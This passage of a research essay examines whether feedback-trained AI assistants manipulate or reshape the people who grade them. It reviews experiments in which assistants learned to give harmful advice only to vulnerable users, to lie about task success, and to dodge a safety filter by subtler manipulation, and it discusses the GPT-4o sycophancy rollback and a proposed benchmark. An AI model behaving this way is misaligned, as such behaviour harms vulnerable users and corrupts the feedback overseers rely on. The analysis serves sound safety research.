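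Such selective harm is easy to miss. If the assistant gave harmful advice to every vulnerable user and to nobody else, a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would find two harmful ones on average, and would have a 13% chance of finding none. Williams and colleagues argue that users are easier to exploit in this way than paid raters, because an assistant usually knows nothing about the rater who will grade it.

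Scores on standard public tests of sycophancy and toxic language also often barely changed after training, even when every user had rewarded harmful replies. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original model's. Parikh's scenes might miss targeting for the same reason, because every model talks to the same few scripted users, who may lack the cues that trigger it.

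Two attempts to correct the assistant had limited success. Mixing in examples from safety training hardly reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data, but it improved the test scores. The team also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful replies before each round of training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped lying about its success and learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to recognise as manipulation. In the therapy and political settings, the assistant kept producing harmful replies even though it was learning only from borderline cases that had passed the filter.

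These results strongly support the premise that training on feedback can reward influence over the grader, at least where some graders reward bad behaviour. They are much weaker evidence that an assistant can change a grader's standards. The simulated users began each conversation afresh, so their experience with the assistant in one conversation could not affect how they rated the next. For this reason, Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in people. Most of what they found is therefore sycophancy or deception. The advice setting comes closest to evaluator shaping, because users who took the harmful step enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, but the team acknowledges that this setup is unrealistic.

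### The repeat with larger models

The team repeated the training on several of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Harmful behaviour rose significantly in these too, so the effect isn't specific to one Llama model, and it also occurs in a model more than three times as large.

These results don't establish a capability slope. The team tuned the training less thoroughly for Gemma than for Llama and regards the Gemma figures as a lower bound, so a difference between sizes could reflect tuning. The team had no matched copies, and it measured how often the assistant behaved badly, which is closer to propensity than to any shift in the user. If training pushes models of every size close to the maximum rate of bad behaviour, their final rates can't show a slope even if the larger ones learn faster or manipulate more skilfully.

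Harmful behaviour did not increase much when exploratory runs extended conversations from one or two turns to as many as ten, contrary to what the recommender study would suggest about longer planning. Training also became unstable in these runs. Williams and colleagues attribute the results to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. This is plausible, but their experiments don't confirm it.

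Later work has tested parts of this with real people. When Han and colleagues trained Meta's assistant on real users' heart reactions, the results were much milder, but averages across all users could hide behaviour aimed at 2% of them. Williams and colleagues had cited the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from human evaluators. Micah Carroll, who co-led the 2024 work on simulated users, has since helped to call that study into question. The case that this kind of training produces manipulation in practice now depends more on how realistic the simulated users are.

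### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

Language models are unusually easy to please when they play users. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took about 1,000 real conversations with chatbots and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 playing a detailed character wrote 2,102. The simulators that relied on instructions alone praised the chatbot far more often and revealed more about themselves than real users did.

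If a simulated user approves of nearly everything, an assistant gains little by flattering it, and the experiment will understate the incentive to flatter. If any friendly remark pleases the user, the experiment could overstate how well flattery works. Simulated users who reveal a lot about themselves also make it easier for an assistant to find the vulnerable ones, so it may learn targeting more easily from simulated conversations than from real ones.

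UserLM, a simulator trained on real users' messages, came closest to people in most respects. You would have to change 6.7% of its feedback labels to match the real mix of praise, complaints, requests to try again and other feedback, compared with 25% to 45% for the other simulators. Some of the test conversations came from the same collection as UserLM's training data, so the comparison is biased in its favor.

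The choice of simulator can also change an assistant's score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as a shop assistant and changed only the model playing the customer. The assistant completed 67.0% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the customer and 75.9% when it was Sonnet 4.5. A researcher who updated the simulator between two tests could have mistaken this difference for an improvement in the assistant.

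The team then gave 18 of the tasks to people. With American participants, the assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the 50% average with simulated customers on the same tasks. But it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Part of this mismatch comes from sorting the tasks by only five simulated runs each. If the assistant's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time. Its higher success rate with people on the tasks it had always failed is therefore partly due to chance.

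The mismatch was larger for some groups, averaging 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. These figures don't measure how well models imitate gullible or lonely people, but they are a reason not to assume that a simulator that works for most people also works for a small minority. The finding about 2% of users depends on such a minority.

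*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) tests whether models can stand in for people deciding whether to accept an AI's answer or look it up, a decision that matters for shaping. In an earlier experiment, 50 people made this choice after reading the beginning of an answer that sounded more or less certain. Wang and Hu gave the same questions to models with up to 72 billion parameters. Some models were useless as stand-ins, including one that always looked the answer up. Of the four tested with a more careful method, the best differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 points, and the largest by 30.9.

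The largest model still put the conditions in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Its estimates of how much people's reliance differed between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 19.6 points on average, whereas assuming no difference would have given an error of 4.6. As with the learned recommender users, the order of the effects was much more trustworthy than their sizes. Wang and Hu could compare the model only with a published table of averages, and they had to guess which certainty phrases had appeared with which questions. The exact errors are therefore less certain than the general finding that the model estimated these differences poorly.

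The most encouraging evidence comes from *SimulatorArena*, by Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025). They collected 909 conversations in which people worked on maths problems or documents with nine models. Giving a simulator a detailed profile of each person, including what they knew and how they wrote, raised the correlation between ratings based on the simulated conversations and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. The simulation cost less than 3% as much as using people.

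But the team drew the profiles from the same conversations that the simulator then had to imitate. This can show whether profiles help, but not whether the simulator can predict how a new person will behave. A separate model also gave the ratings after reading the conversation, so even if the simulator imitated a user's messages convincingly, the ratings might still differ from the user's own. Even among participants who worked with the same assistant on the same document topic, 78.5% of pairs rated the interaction differently.

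All four comparisons concern how people behave at a single point in time. To study evaluator shaping, a simulator must also change as people change. A model that imitates Dana perfectly in January could still be wrong about how Dana behaves in June. A language model with fixed weights has no lasting standards to shift, so its reactions can change only through the text it receives, such as a record of earlier conversations, or through a separate model of how people's standards change.

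### Stronger assistants and stronger simulators

Suppose a simulated user gives a thumbs up to any reply that repeats the user's words. A small assistant may never discover this quirk, while a large one discovers it quickly and uses it in every reply. The larger assistant's ratings rise, and its influence appears to grow with capability, although no real person would have reacted that way. If more capable assistants are better at finding such quirks, the error will grow with capability and distort the trend researchers are trying to measure.

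The obvious remedy is to use a more capable simulator for a more capable assistant, but that changes the yardstick. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade. Here are invented shifts in a simulated user's grades, in points:

| | Smaller simulator | Larger simulator |
|---|---|---|
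| Smaller assistant | 4 | 1 |
| Larger assistant | 7 | 2 |

When the simulator is kept fixed, the larger assistant causes a bigger shift than the smaller one, by 3 points with one simulator and 1 point with the other. The table doesn't show which increase is closer to the truth for people. A team that upgrades the assistant and the simulator together sees the shift fall from 4 points to 2, and may wrongly conclude that the problem is disappearing.

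Persuadability may not even rise or fall steadily with a simulator's size. In a master's thesis, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) had nine language models play different characters and argue with one another about propaganda statements. Roy asked each listener about its belief in five ways, before and after it read an argument, to measure how much its answers changed. Among the four Qwen1.5 models, which ranged from 1.8 to 14 billion parameters, the 7-billion-parameter model was the easiest to persuade, while the 14-billion-parameter model hardly changed its answers, whichever model was arguing.

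Across all nine models, measured influence depended much more on the listener than on the persuader. The most persuadable listener moved about six times as far as the most resistant one, while the best persuader's average effect was only about 26% greater than the worst's. If a team replaced the smallest Qwen simulator with the 7-billion-parameter one, every assistant would probably look more influential. Switching to the largest would make nearly all of that apparent influence disappear.

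Larger Qwen models also had little or no advantage as persuaders, and sometimes did slightly worse. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion of real people rose with model size. The Qwen models cover only about an eightfold range in size, over which their slope would predict a gain of roughly 1.4 points, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other. A researcher with only the Qwen results, however, might have missed the slope found in real people.

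Roy's score also measures how far a belief moved but not the direction. A listener that became more opposed to an argument would count as persuaded, as would one that gave erratic answers after reading a longer prompt. The thesis included no human participants, so the finding that a mid-sized model was persuadable is best taken as a warning about simulators rather than as evidence about people.

### A benchmark for evaluator shaping

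A useful benchmark would start with four models from one open family, spaced evenly over a hundredfold range of training compute. Each model would have a feedback-trained version and a matched copy, as described earlier. Researchers would put equal effort into tuning at each size, unlike in the Gemma-2 repeat, and train each version three times to see how much results vary by chance.

All the feedback-trained models should learn from the same feedback, which researchers could arrange in two ways. They could give every model the same stored collection of rated replies. That makes the comparison clean, but a large model then gets no reward for discovering a new way to influence people. Alternatively, each model could produce its own replies, and the same simulated users could rate them. The models could then discover new ways to influence people, which is probably where larger models have the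 greatest advantage. Running both versions would show how much of any slope comes from discovery.

The benchmark should use at least five simulators from different companies, three for training and two only for testing. These would stay frozen while the assistants get larger. In a separate comparison, researchers would keep the assistants fixed and vary the size of the simulator, to fill in every cell of a table like the one above. With four assistant sizes, two kinds of training, three training simulators and three repeats, the benchmark needs 72 training runs for each way of supplying feedback. The matched copies don't learn from the simulators, so sharing them across simulators would reduce the number of runs.

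#### Fitting the simulators to people

A year-long panel like the one described earlier would supply the missing information about change if it also recorded people's conversations. Researchers could then train a model to predict a person's next grades from their earlier grades and the conversations in between, much as the recommender study inferred preferences from choices.

Researchers would fit this model to, say, 80% of the panel and test it on the rest. They should also leave out one version of the assistant entirely, because the benchmark will use the model to predict how people would react to assistants that nobody on the panel has used. The model should at least predict the changes better than assuming that nobody changes, which Wang and Hu's models failed to do in their task. Researchers could also run part of the panel twice with different people, to see how closely one group's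 results predict the other's.

A simulator can predict the size of each assistant's effect fairly accurately and still misjudge the difference between them. In an invented case, an older assistant shifts the held-out people's grades by 1 point and a newer one shifts them by 4. Simulator A predicts shifts of 5 and 8, and simulator B predicts 2 and 3. B is closer to the truth for both assistants, but its predictions differ by only 1 point when the real difference is 3. A overestimates both shifts by 4 points but gets the difference exactly right. A would therefore be the better choice for estimating a slope, though it would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the shifts were small.

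#### Measuring standards and closing the loop

Each simulated user would grade anchor pairs before and after several simulated weeks of using the assistant, and an identical copy would do the same without using the assistant.

Next, researchers would train a new reward model on ratings from the changed users and use it to train another assistant of the same size. Repeating this several times would show whether the loop feeds itself. Suppose the first version moves users by 2 points, and each later version adds half as much as the one before. The total approaches

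2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4 points

and then stays there. If each version instead added 1.1 times as much as its predecessor, the shift would keep growing until the grades reached the end of their scale. Doing this at each model size would show whether that factor, 0.5 or 1.1 here, rises with capability.

The benchmark should also include ways to correct the assistant's influence, because people who think this influence is small and kept in check don't claim that an unrestrained loop is harmless. Simulated users should be able to complain or switch to a rival assistant, and some runs should include a filter like the one Williams and colleagues used. If a filter removes 80% of the shift caused by the smallest assistant but only 30% of the shift caused by the largest, correction isn't keeping up with capability. Researchers should also test the largest assistant with a stronger filter,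 since developers would have one by the time they built an assistant that large.

### Results that would favour each view

The invented figures below are the induced shifts, in points, for the smallest and largest assistants. Each shows how much the feedback-trained version exceeds its matched copy.

| Result | With the simulator used in training | With simulators kept for testing |
|---|---|---|
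| Influence that carries over | 2 → 8 | 2 → 6 |
| Exploiting a quirk | 2 → 8 | 1 → 1 |
| No growth | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1 |

If the amplification thesis is right, an assistant's influence should carry over to unfamiliar simulators and grow with the assistant's size, even when correction is in place. If the growth appears only with the simulator used in training, the larger assistants have mostly learned to exploit that simulator. Real assistants might also learn to exploit people's quirks, but the experiment wouldn't show whether people have quirks as useful to an assistant as the simulator's.

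If the assistants' influence on simulated users does not grow with capability, that would favour the small-and-checked view, provided that the simulated users can change. To check this, researchers should have them talk to an assistant instructed to change their standards. If even that assistant has no effect, the simulated users may be as immovable as Roy's largest Qwen model, and the lack of growth would be uninformative.

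Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than it looks, because language models learn from much the same text and may share the same quirks. The likelihood ratio introduced earlier gives a rough idea of how much to believe a result. If a growing shift would appear in 80% of such experiments when the amplification thesis was true, and in 50% when it was false because assistants exploit the simulator, then finding one would favour the thesis by only 1.6 to 1. Someone who started out 50% confident in the thesis should move to about 62%. That figure would rise to 73% if tests on unfamiliar simulators cut the false-alarm rate to 30%, and to 89% if simulators that had passed the test on held-out people cut it to 10%.

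A failure to find growth also calls for caution. With the same starting figures and no human data, it should lower the probability of the thesis from 50% to about 29%. These percentages are guesses, but they show why a realistic simulator could be more useful than dozens of extra training runs.

Researchers can check a simulated result against people before running a full panel. If the simulators predict that the largest assistant will shift grades by 6 points more than the smallest over three weeks, the team can randomly assign people to those two assistants for the same period. With a standard deviation of 20 points, about 175 people per group would be enough to detect that difference. This check would have to leave out assistants that learned to encourage drug use or violence, because they are unsafe for people to use, so the most alarming predictions would remain the hardest to confirm.

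## What deployed assistants have already shown: conversation records and the GPT-4o update

Hundreds of millions of people have used assistants that developers trained partly on users' approval. The companies have records of what people asked, how they rated the replies, and when each model changed. These records are most useful for testing the second half of the small-and-checked view, that users, developers, competitors and regulators restrain whatever shaping occurs. Two cases are public in some detail. Anthropic has analysed conversations with its assistant, Claude, and OpenAI has explained how it came to release and then withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o.

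### Disempowerment potential in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation might lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so the team measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation has one of these effects.

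A smaller Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Potential for reality distortion is mild if the assistant is sycophantic or leaves a minor error uncorrected, and severe if it confirms a delusion or presents invented information. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human rating. This is a lenient test, because a rater who always answered "mild" would pass it on everything except severe cases.

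Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 conversations daily. Severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Dana's evening conversations are in the first group. The assistant usually distorted reality by validating what the user already believed, most often about what someone else, such as a partner, was thinking or feeling.

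These rates fit the "small" part of the small-and-checked view, but a rate per conversation doesn't measure how many people are affected. If severe cases were spread evenly across users, someone with 1,000 conversations a year would have a 53% chance of at least one. If they were concentrated among a few users, far fewer people would have one, but those people would have them repeatedly. The team examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't tell how the cases were distributed or whether anyone's standards changed.

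The ratings give more reason for concern. Anthropic also keeps conversations that users have marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users approved of those with moderate or severe potential more often than average. Approval was also above average where the user had visibly adopted a false belief. It was well below average where users had acted against their own values on the assistant's advice or script, often because they said they regretted it. So users seem to give higher ratings to influence they don't notice and lower ratings to influence they come to regret. This evidence is limited because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more balanced reply. Someone who arrives with a grievance and wants company may rate generously whatever the assistant does.

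A company doesn't have to train its model directly on user ratings, though. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then selected the replies that a standard Anthropic reward model scored highest. This hardly changed the share of disempowering replies. The reward model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, did not reproduce the preference found in the raw ratings. This is modest support for the view that the influence is small and kept in check. But selection didn't noticeably reduce disempowering replies either, and the model that classified the replies was inconsistent enough to hide a small effect.

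### Why the share of flagged conversations rose

Sharma and colleagues classified 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs also became more common in the summer, reaching about 1% of conversations by August before partly declining.

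The rise began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The team warns against attributing it to any model version, partly because it unfolded over months, whereas a release acting alone should have produced a jump. They offer several other explanations:

- People may have brought more personal subjects to Claude. This can't be the whole explanation, because the flagged share also rose within the riskiest subjects.
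- Users may have become more willing to reveal that they were struggling, or more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings.
- As models improved, people may have sent fewer complaints about simple failures, so that other kinds of conversation made up more of the ratings.

The monthly figures allow a rough check of the last explanation. Thumbs-down ratings fell from 18.5% of the total in May 2025 to 16.3% in October. If some complaints had disappeared and nothing else had changed, the share of every other kind of conversation would have grown by only about 3%, for example from 5% to 5.15%, which is too little to produce a sharp rise. But satisfied programmers may also have stopped rating, and software's share of the ratings did fall, so a change in who gives ratings could explain more than this calculation suggests.

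We might also expect a gradual rise if using the assistant changed people. Sharma and colleagues mention that longer exposure to Claude may make people more comfortable asking it for personal advice. That doesn't show whether exposure also changes what they reward. The share of ratings that were thumbs-up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, but without anchor items nobody can tell whether the replies or the raters had changed.

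### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had combined several training changes in the GPT‑4o update, including fresher data, better use of memory, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company adds that it relied too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

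OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account describes a test in which it removed one component at a time, so any estimate of how much the ratings contributed relies on the company's judgement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report more firmly that OpenAI's teams traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

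Three kinds of test failed to stop the release. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of its pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in a small trial preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the experts' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

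By Sunday 27 April, about three days after the update began rolling out, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours and finished about five days after the rollout began.

This is fast, and it supports the small-and-checked view. But the ratings and return visits OpenAI measured beforehand favoured the update. Open complaint seems to have stopped it, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the most vocal users hated it at once. Trial users may have enjoyed a few warm replies, while users of the released version got tired of constant praise and compared examples in public.

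The episode supports the premise that feedback can reward a model for influencing its grader. But like the sign-offs at Meta, it is better evidence of sycophancy than of evaluator shaping. Five days is also probably too short to change many people's standards.

### The version that OpenAI restored

The five-day figure covers only the last update. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reported that, while OpenAI was still working on fixes, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that OpenAI restored dated from late March and was one of those he meant. OpenAI described it as more balanced, and it may well have been more balanced than its successor.

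Warnings had come earlier, in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI wasn't then searching conversations for signs of distress. The late-March version later became the default again, until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August. People used it for about 18 weeks in all, some 25 times as long as the version that caused the outcry, so it had the larger total effect unless its effect per week was less than a twenty-fifth as strong.

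OpenAI kept the March version because going further back would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. This is a reason to think correction could become harder as systems improve. If a flattering release also has valuable new abilities, a company loses more by withdrawing it and will tolerate more flattery before doing so. The company could instead retrain the model to flatter less while keeping its abilities, but that takes longer than restoring an old version.

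### Protests when GPT-4o was withdrawn

When GPT-5 became the default, most users lost access to GPT-4o. Many objected under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite more protests. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Fortune* that users objected partly to the newer model's colder personality.

If GPT-4o had changed what these people wanted from an assistant, and they then resisted a less flattering replacement, this would be close to the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, mentions a researcher who treats attachment to a model as a safety concern because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The paper also finds support for interpreting the protests as grief rather than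 as a considered judgement that the newer model was less capable.

The posts suggest several motives. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many people also objected to having no choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Yiwen Wu, 2026) analysed 61,846 posts over eight months and found the same mixture of personal attachment, doubts about the replacement and complaints about how OpenAI made its decisions. One such decision, which OpenAI confirmed in September 2025, was that it could switch a sensitive conversation to another model even if the user had chosen GPT-4o.

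People who lose a familiar tool often protest, and Yiwen Wu points out that leaving a service is hard when your habits don't transfer to another. The reaction also depended on more than the model, since *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found the language of attachment in 78.4% of Japanese posts but only 38.2% of English ones. These samples represent only people who chose to post, and Lai's 1,482 posts came from just 381 accounts.

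Loyalty, an old taste for warmth and a changed standard would all produce protests. Researchers could have separated them with measurements like these:

| Explanation | Grades for anonymous anchor replies | After months with the successor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o changed people's standards | Moved towards its style while they used it | Still favour its style, at least for a while |
| They had always liked its style | Favoured its style before they used it | Still favour its style |
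| They were used to the product | Show no special liking for its style | Objections fade as they form new habits |

The protests show that users can slow a correction, whatever their reasons. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for 190 days after GPT-5 replaced it as the default. We can't tell from the protests whether GPT-4o shaped its evaluators, because nobody seems to have published grades that people gave before using it.

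The protests also affected later models. When it announced the retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including improvements to personality. If using GPT-4o created that preference, then the model influenced its evaluators, whose feedback influenced its successors. But these users may always have wanted a warm assistant, in which case OpenAI was responding to a preference that GPT-4o hadn't created.

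By then, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose GPT-4o on a given day. But most people keep a product's default model, and OpenAI had given the newer models warmer options, so someone who had come to expect warmth could get it without choosing GPT-4o. The low share therefore doesn't establish that nearly everyone had adapted, and it is weak support for the small-and-checked view.

### Whether the checks worked

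Users and developers both helped correct GPT-4o's sycophancy, but at times they also hindered its correction. Users complained about the April update and then defended GPT-4o. OpenAI reversed one version in days, left a milder one in place for months, and has since made its models less sycophantic. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* cites the company's claim that GPT-5 gave over two thirds fewer sycophantic answers than earlier models, and reports that the non-profit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to encourage delusions or dependence. Both fit Parikh's finding that newer models generally give way less often.

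Competition did not reliably discourage flattery, since a rival can attract users who miss it as well as users who are tired of it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

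OpenAI later faced at least 13 lawsuits, according to Tom's Hardware, after reports linked long exchanges with GPT-4o to suicides and violence. The reports don't establish that the model caused these events. Lawsuits may still make companies more careful, but they are brought over serious harm to particular people, and a small shift in the grades that millions of users give would give nobody grounds to sue.

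### Four measures for every release

Developers could make these checks measurable by recording the same four quantities for each release.

**Time to detection** runs from the day a fault first reaches users to the day the developer recognises it. **Time to correction** runs from the same starting day until the faulty behaviour is gone. The public record allows only rough estimates:

| Fault | First in use | Detected after | Corrected after |
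|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 update to GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 3 days | 5 days |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o | Late March 2025 | About a month, or less | About 19 weeks |
| Teaser phrases in GPT-5.3 | 3 March 2026 or earlier | Unknown | About 2 weeks or more |

The last row concerns hints and cliffhangers that encourage people to keep chatting. TechRound reports that OpenAI reduced them in an update in mid-March 2026. OpenAI had released the model on 3 March, and its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), acknowledged that problems of tone don't always show up in benchmarks. TechRound suggests that such phrases had already appeared in earlier versions, so the problem may have lasted far longer than the two weeks between release and update.

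Three faults at one company can't establish a trend, and the list omits any faults that nobody noticed. A developer that catches only obvious faults will therefore have a misleadingly good average. To correct for this, developers should keep every released version and run each new test on all of them, so that a fault found in 2027 can be traced to the release that introduced it.

**The share of users affected** should be calculated from people rather than conversations, for the reason given above. To measure evaluator shaping, the developer should also record the share of its ratings that comes from affected users, since heavy users may rate more often. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If these users each gave ten times as many ratings as everyone else, they would supply about 1.5% of the data.

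Restoring an old model brings back its old behaviour at once, but the people who used the faulty one may keep their new standards. Developers could measure **the share of the shift in evaluators' standards that reverses** by using anchor items a couple of months after the correction, as in the break at the end of the year-long panel. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published such a figure.

Multiplying the measures by the speed at which an assistant shifts grades gives a rough estimate of the lasting shift, averaged over all evaluators:

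lasting shift = share affected × points per week × weeks to correction × (1 − share reversed)

Suppose a faulty release affects 20% of evaluators and moves their grades by 0.5 points a week for 10 weeks, and half of the shift later reverses. The average lasting shift across all evaluators is 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5 points. A later release moves grades three times as fast, and the developer corrects it in 5 weeks instead of 10. The lasting shift still rises to 0.2 × 1.5 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.75 points, because the weekly shift tripled while the correction time only halved. To keep the lasting shift at 0.5 points, the developer would have had to correct the later release in a little over 3 weeks.

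### Keeping a random group on the older model

Conversation records alone can't show how much of a shift the assistant caused. *The GPT-4o Shock* treats the model's withdrawal in August 2025 as a natural experiment, but nearly everyone lost access at the same time, so there was no comparison group. The people who later chose GPT-4o wouldn't make a good comparison group because they already admired it.

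A developer could solve this by keeping a random sample of users, say 1%, on the older model for several months after a release. Companies already run short trials before launch, as OpenAI did, but this group would remain after launch, and the developer would measure changes in the users themselves as well as their approval and use of the model.

Such a group would help explain a rise like the one at Anthropic. Suppose the share of conversations with disempowerment potential rises from 2% to 5% among people who get the new model, and from 2% to 4% among those kept on the old one. The new model then accounts for only 1 of the 3 percentage points. For this comparison, the developer should take a random sample of all conversations, not just rated ones, since a new model can also change which users give ratings.

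To find out whether the raters themselves had changed, the developer could briefly show people in both groups replies from both models, without saying which model wrote them. These are invented shares of thumbs-up ratings:

| | Old model's replies | New model's replies |
|---|---|---|
| People kept on the old model | 76% | 80% |
| People given the new model | 74% | 83% |

People who had stayed with the old model preferred the new model's replies by 4 points, which reflects how good or how flattering those replies seem to people who aren't used to them. People who had used the new model preferred its replies by 9 points, and the extra 5 points come from a change in the raters. As with the paid raters, part of this difference may come from the old model shifting its own users' preferences toward its replies. Randomly assigning newcomers to one model or the other would help separate the two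 effects.

Large services have more than enough data. Detecting an increase in severe reality distortion from 0.076% to 0.095% of conversations would take about 370,000 independent conversations per group. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, 1% of users would have about a million daily. Conversations with the same person resemble one another, so the test would need more than 370,000 per group, but probably no more than a few weeks' worth.

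The harder problems are practical and ethical. GPT-5 left ChatGPT after about six months, so the developer would sometimes have to run a model past its planned retirement. It would also have to log which model wrote each reply, since the software can switch models mid-conversation. If the new version is much safer, keeping people on the old one could harm them. In August 2025, a comparison group would have remained on a model that was worse at recognising a mental health crisis. Developers should leave out people at obvious risk, tell the others that their model may differ, and end the comparison early if one version proves dangerous.

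Nobody outside OpenAI can test how the two 2025 versions of GPT-4o affect people unless the company makes them available again. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that software developers can still use the models it removed from ChatGPT. But Yiwen Wu notes that the most recent fixed version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, before either 2025 version. In February 2026, OpenAI removed the version that changed as ChatGPT was updated.

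### Trends that would favour each view

The amplification thesis predicts that the lasting shift will grow over successive releases, even if developers detect and correct faults faster. In the test with both models' replies, the gap caused by changed raters should widen with each release, and more so for feedback-trained models than for the matched copies described earlier. The share of the shift that reverses should fall. Complaints per flattering reply should also fall as people come to expect flattery, which a developer could check by counting flattering replies with a fixed classifier.

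If the small-and-checked view is right, the lasting shift should shrink or stay below the limit the developer set in advance. Developers should also find more faults before release, so that users are never exposed to them. After OpenAI withdrew the April update, it promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. A count of the launches it has blocked or changed for this reason would be useful evidence.

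A shorter time to correction would support this view only if the faults were equally hard to notice. Developers may get faster at removing obvious flattery while subtler flattery lasts longer, as the milder version of GPT-4o did in 2025.
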